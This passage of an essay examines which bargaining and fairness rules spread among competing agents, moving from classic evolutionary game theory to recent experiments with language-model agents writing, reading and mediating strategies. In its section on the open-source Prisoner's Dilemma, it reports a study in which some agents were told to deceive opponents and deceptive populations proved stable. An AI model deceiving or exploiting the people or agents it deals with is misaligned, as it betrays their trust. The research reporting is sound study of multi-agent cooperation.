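|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.333 | 0.275 | 0.300 |
| 20% | 0.333 | 0.300 | 0.267 |
| 33⅓% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.167 |

Being fair becomes the best choice once more than a third of the population is fair. Fairness can spread from a smaller start if successful types grow gradually, with each type's share of the population changing every generation in proportion to its payoff. If 20% are fair at the start, the greedy players decline first, which helps the fair players eventually take over. If only 15% are fair, they die out and the population ends up half modest and half greedy.

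The philosopher Brian Skyrms and colleagues simulated games like this in the 1990s, with more possible demands and random starting populations. Equal division took over in somewhat more than 60% of runs, and most of the others ended in a mixture of greedy and modest players. When players on a grid bargained only with their neighbours and copied the most successful ones, equal division took over almost every time. Fair players who live close together mostly meet each other, so they can do well even when they are rare overall.

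### When players can see whom they face

A program that reads its opponent's code can treat greedy and modest opponents differently. Suppose a fair program accepts a greedy opponent's demand with probability just under 3/4. The greedy opponent then averages just under 1/2, and the fair program about 1/4. In the half-modest, half-greedy population, the fair program averages about 3/8, which is more than the 1/3 that the other programs average. It can therefore spread from a single copy and eventually take over.

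A more opportunistic program would do better still. If it asks modest opponents for 2/3 and otherwise behaves like the capping program, it averages 11/24, or about 0.46. It therefore spreads faster than the fair program as long as modest players remain. Once they are gone, the two programs behave identically.

### Which division lasts

An equal split is an obvious candidate when the players are in the same position. Young (1993), in *An evolutionary model of bargaining*, studied which division becomes customary when their positions may differ. The model repeatedly matches people from two populations. They have limited foresight and usually choose whichever demand would do best against the other side's recent demands, but they occasionally make mistakes.

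Once a division is customary, only a run of mistakes can displace it. As mistakes become rarer, the populations spend almost all their time at the division that is hardest to displace, which is approximately the Nash solution.

Suppose the custom in the lopsided bargaining problem is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, (2/3, 2/3), and some player 2s mistakenly ask for 0.005 more, which leaves 0.01 less for player 1. A player 1 that gives way loses about 1.5% of its payoff, while one that insists loses all of it whenever it meets a higher demand. Player 1s therefore give way once they expect more than about 1.5% of player 2s to make the higher demand. If player 1s mistakenly ask for 0.01 more instead, a player 2 that gives way loses only 0.75% of its payoff. Half as many mistakes are enough to make player 2s give way, so the custom tends to drift in player 1's favour. At the Nash solution, (1,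 1/2), either player would lose 1% of its payoff by giving way to a demand of the same size, so the custom doesn't tend to drift in either direction.

This argument for the Nash solution is better than most because it doesn't require anyone to consider the solution fair or accept a procedure that selects it. *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model* (Sáez-Martí and Weibull, 1999) adds players who anticipate the other side's best reply and respond to that. This sometimes gives them an advantage, but the Nash solution remains the only long-run outcome if everyone is equally well informed about past play.

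Other changes do affect the result. *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences* (Robles, 2003) lets players discount future payoffs at different rates. Their discount factors then become weights in the Nash solution, which favours the more patient side. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) changes the model of mistakes so that players are less likely to make those that would lose them more, and obtains new bargaining solutions. The favoured division therefore depends on how players make mistakes, much as the winner in meta-bargaining depended on the procedure. If programs rarely make mistakes, a custom other than the favoured division could last a very long time.

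### Learners with different ideas of fairness

Experiments with artificial agents have mostly tested whether they cooperate, which is easier than agreeing on a division. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) is an early exception. In one of its repeated games, two players each choose B or S. They get (4, 1) if both choose B, (2, 2) if both choose S, and nothing if they choose differently. Both choosing B gives the highest total, while both choosing S gives the most to the worse-off player. The Nash solution is to toss a coin between these two outcomes, which gives expected payoffs of (3, 1.5).

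Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games, the agents usually still cooperated. In games with several reasonable divisions, they did slightly worse if they had trained on the same idea of fairness and much worse if they had trained on different ones.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a set of acceptable fairness criteria. An agent that noticed its opponent following a different criterion would pick again from its own set, and it punished only real defection. Coordination then failed only when the two sets had nothing in common. But this rewarded agents that accepted only one criterion, because an opponent that accepted both ended up following that one.

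This experiment measures how much players lose by disagreeing about fairness, and it gives them some reason to accept more than one rule. It doesn't test whether a particular rule spreads, because successful agents don't replace unsuccessful ones.

### Language models writing and reading strategies

Newer experiments include that kind of competition but leave out the disagreement over division. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first checked whether large language models (LLMs) could understand strategic code. In 88% of 239 cases, the best model correctly predicted whether a program would keep cooperating with an unconditional cooperator, even with the programs' names hidden.

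They then had agents running on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The agents played ten matches, and between matches each could read its opponent's last program and write a new one. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff without deceiving or exploiting anyone, some to use deception where it helped, and some simply to maximise their payoff.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the results to calculate which type would spread if higher earners became more common. An all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable, so the winning type can depend on the starting mix, as in the demand game. In a second game, where players collect coins and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix. Both games have an obvious cooperative outcome, so the agents had no reason to argue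 about which deal was fair.

In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also had a language model rewrite programs in response to an opponent's code. Their method solved several coordination games and a cooperative food-gathering task. The results show that language models can search for best replies in code, but they didn't test a division rule either.

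In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced programs with short written strategies. One player reads the other's strategy and either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all, and a language model judges what the strategy requires. Nine strategies played each other in both roles. The top three each shared with some opponents but not others, while "always share" came eighth and "always take" came last.

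Of the top three, one took everything from players who shared unconditionally, because their generosity rewards selfish players, and another took everything from anyone who would exploit an unconditional sharer. These two therefore punished each other, although both were meant to encourage sharing.

Glass simulated 2,000 random starting populations under strong competition. The strategy that punishes generosity survived in 79.6% of them, and the one that protects generous players survived in the other 20.4%. The starting proportions of these two strategies alone predicted the result 91% of the time. This is good evidence that an early lead can decide which norm spreads. But almost everyone in both final populations split the units equally. The competition was between ways of enforcing that split, and the game offered no other way to share.

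### Mediators, contracts and demands

Players can also delegate their choices to a mediator, whose actions depend on which players have delegated to it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models in four social dilemmas. The models proposed mediators and voted on which to use. In separate tests, they proposed and voted on contracts that made payments depend on the players' actions. The table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

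| | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

With a suitable mechanism, competition therefore made the population more cooperative. But the models did not always gain equally. When all six were equally common, one version of Gemini 3 Flash averaged 1.14 under contracts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56. A score above 1 must come partly at other players' expense, so the division of gains mattered. Tewolde and colleagues measured how much the models gained from cooperation, but did not test whether any rule for dividing the gains would spread.

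In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, including a demand game. The models' cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, but their average demands in matches between different models stayed between 32% and 51%. So a model's willingness to cooperate is a poor predictor of how much it will demand.

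Demands that low would be easy to exploit, because a player can safely claim 59% against an opponent that never asks for more than 41%. In the three-demand game, the first greedy player earns more than a fair player if over three-quarters of the population is modest. Affonso didn't let the more successful models spread, so the study can't show whether low demands would survive competition.

Experimenters may also choose the division rule themselves. In one game from *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. If their requests for an item total more than ten, each gets an amount proportional to its request. An agent that asks for all ten hats when the other asks for five gets 6⅔. This rule rewards exaggerated demands, because asking for all ten of an item guarantees at least five. The agents can't reject the rule,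 so we can't tell from the game whether they would have chosen it.

None of these 2025 and 2026 experiments tests whether a division rule gives agents an incentive to adopt it. A direct test would have programs with different rules compete in lopsided division problems and let the programs that earn more spread.

### How many followers a rule needs

A simple calculation suggests what such a test might find. Suppose every program in the lopsided problem insists on either the Nash solution, (1, 1/2), or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, (2/3, 2/3), and two programs reach a deal only if they use the same rule. Let p be the proportion of player 1s that follow the Nash solution. A player 2 averages p/2 if it follows the Nash solution and 2(1 − p)/3 if it follows the other rule, so it should follow the Nash solution only if p is above 4/7, or about 57%. A player 1 gets more from a deal under the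 Nash solution, so it should follow that rule if more than 40% of player 2s do.

If enough players on both sides already follow a rule, even players it disadvantages gain by adopting it. This pressure comes from what players lose by disagreeing, so capping that loss reduces the pressure. Under Armstrong's lenient version, a player 2 that believes in the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution still gets 1/2 from a player 1 that believes in the Nash solution, the same as it would get by switching. A small penalty for disagreement would restore some incentive to switch.

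### Training agents to use one rule

A participant in an online discussion of conflict between AI systems suggested creating that pressure deliberately. Developers would pick a reasonable bargaining rule, perhaps at random, and train enough AI systems to use it that later systems would treat it as the obvious choice. The participant guessed this might take more than a third of systems, or just the most prominent ones. A third happens to be the threshold in the three-demand example, but the lopsided problem shows the required share depends on the game and who benefits.

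Some evidence suggests that a determined minority can change a convention among language models. In a single run with one model, reported in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), 24 agents had settled on a common name for something. Six committed agents then used another name whatever the others did, and after 162 interactions everyone had switched. Across the models tested, two switched when 20% of agents were committed, five needed at least 30%, two never switched, and another two never formed a convention.

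Models may also share a convention without anyone planning it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes simulations by Flint and colleagues in which agents chose words with probabilities taken from real models. Above a certain population size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A preference acquired in training could therefore determine the outcome for a large population.

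But these agents had no stake in which word won, whereas an agent in the role of player 2 loses a quarter of its payoff if the Nash solution replaces the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Even without such conflicts, *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that guaranteeing a single focal point requires the strong assumptions that players agree on how much each option stands out and break ties the same way.

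Another participant in the discussion replied that a superintelligent system wouldn't need humans to teach it to bargain. The first participant answered that advanced systems will probably descend from today's language models and may apply habits from training without examining them.

The reply is right that capable agents could work out the mathematics themselves, but a player 2 can't choose a rule for the lopsided problem from the mathematics alone, because the choice depends on what the player 1s do. If most of them follow the Nash solution, even a very capable player 2 may follow it too. Early training could therefore matter even to agents that choose carefully. However, agents that read each other's code could agree to abandon an inherited rule if another would make them all better off.

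The effects of training may also not last through enough model generations for a rule to become established. Affonso found that over several generations, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Developers might have to train every new generation on the same rule, and some would have reasons not to.

A mediator with money could provide those reasons more directly. Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, give an example in which two companies choose a communication format for their negotiating agents. Their payoffs are (5, 3) if both choose the first format, (3, 5) if both choose the second, and −2 each if they choose different formats. The mediator promises eight units to any company that chooses the first format when the other doesn't. The first format is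 then better for each company whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator pays nothing.

The same promise could establish a division rule if the players trust the mediator to pay. But the mediator must still decide which rule to support, and the players may disagree. In another of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, banning a bargaining tool raises the two players' total payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers one player's from 3.90 to 3.85. That player would vote against the ban unless the other shared some of its gain, and they would then have to agree on how much to share.
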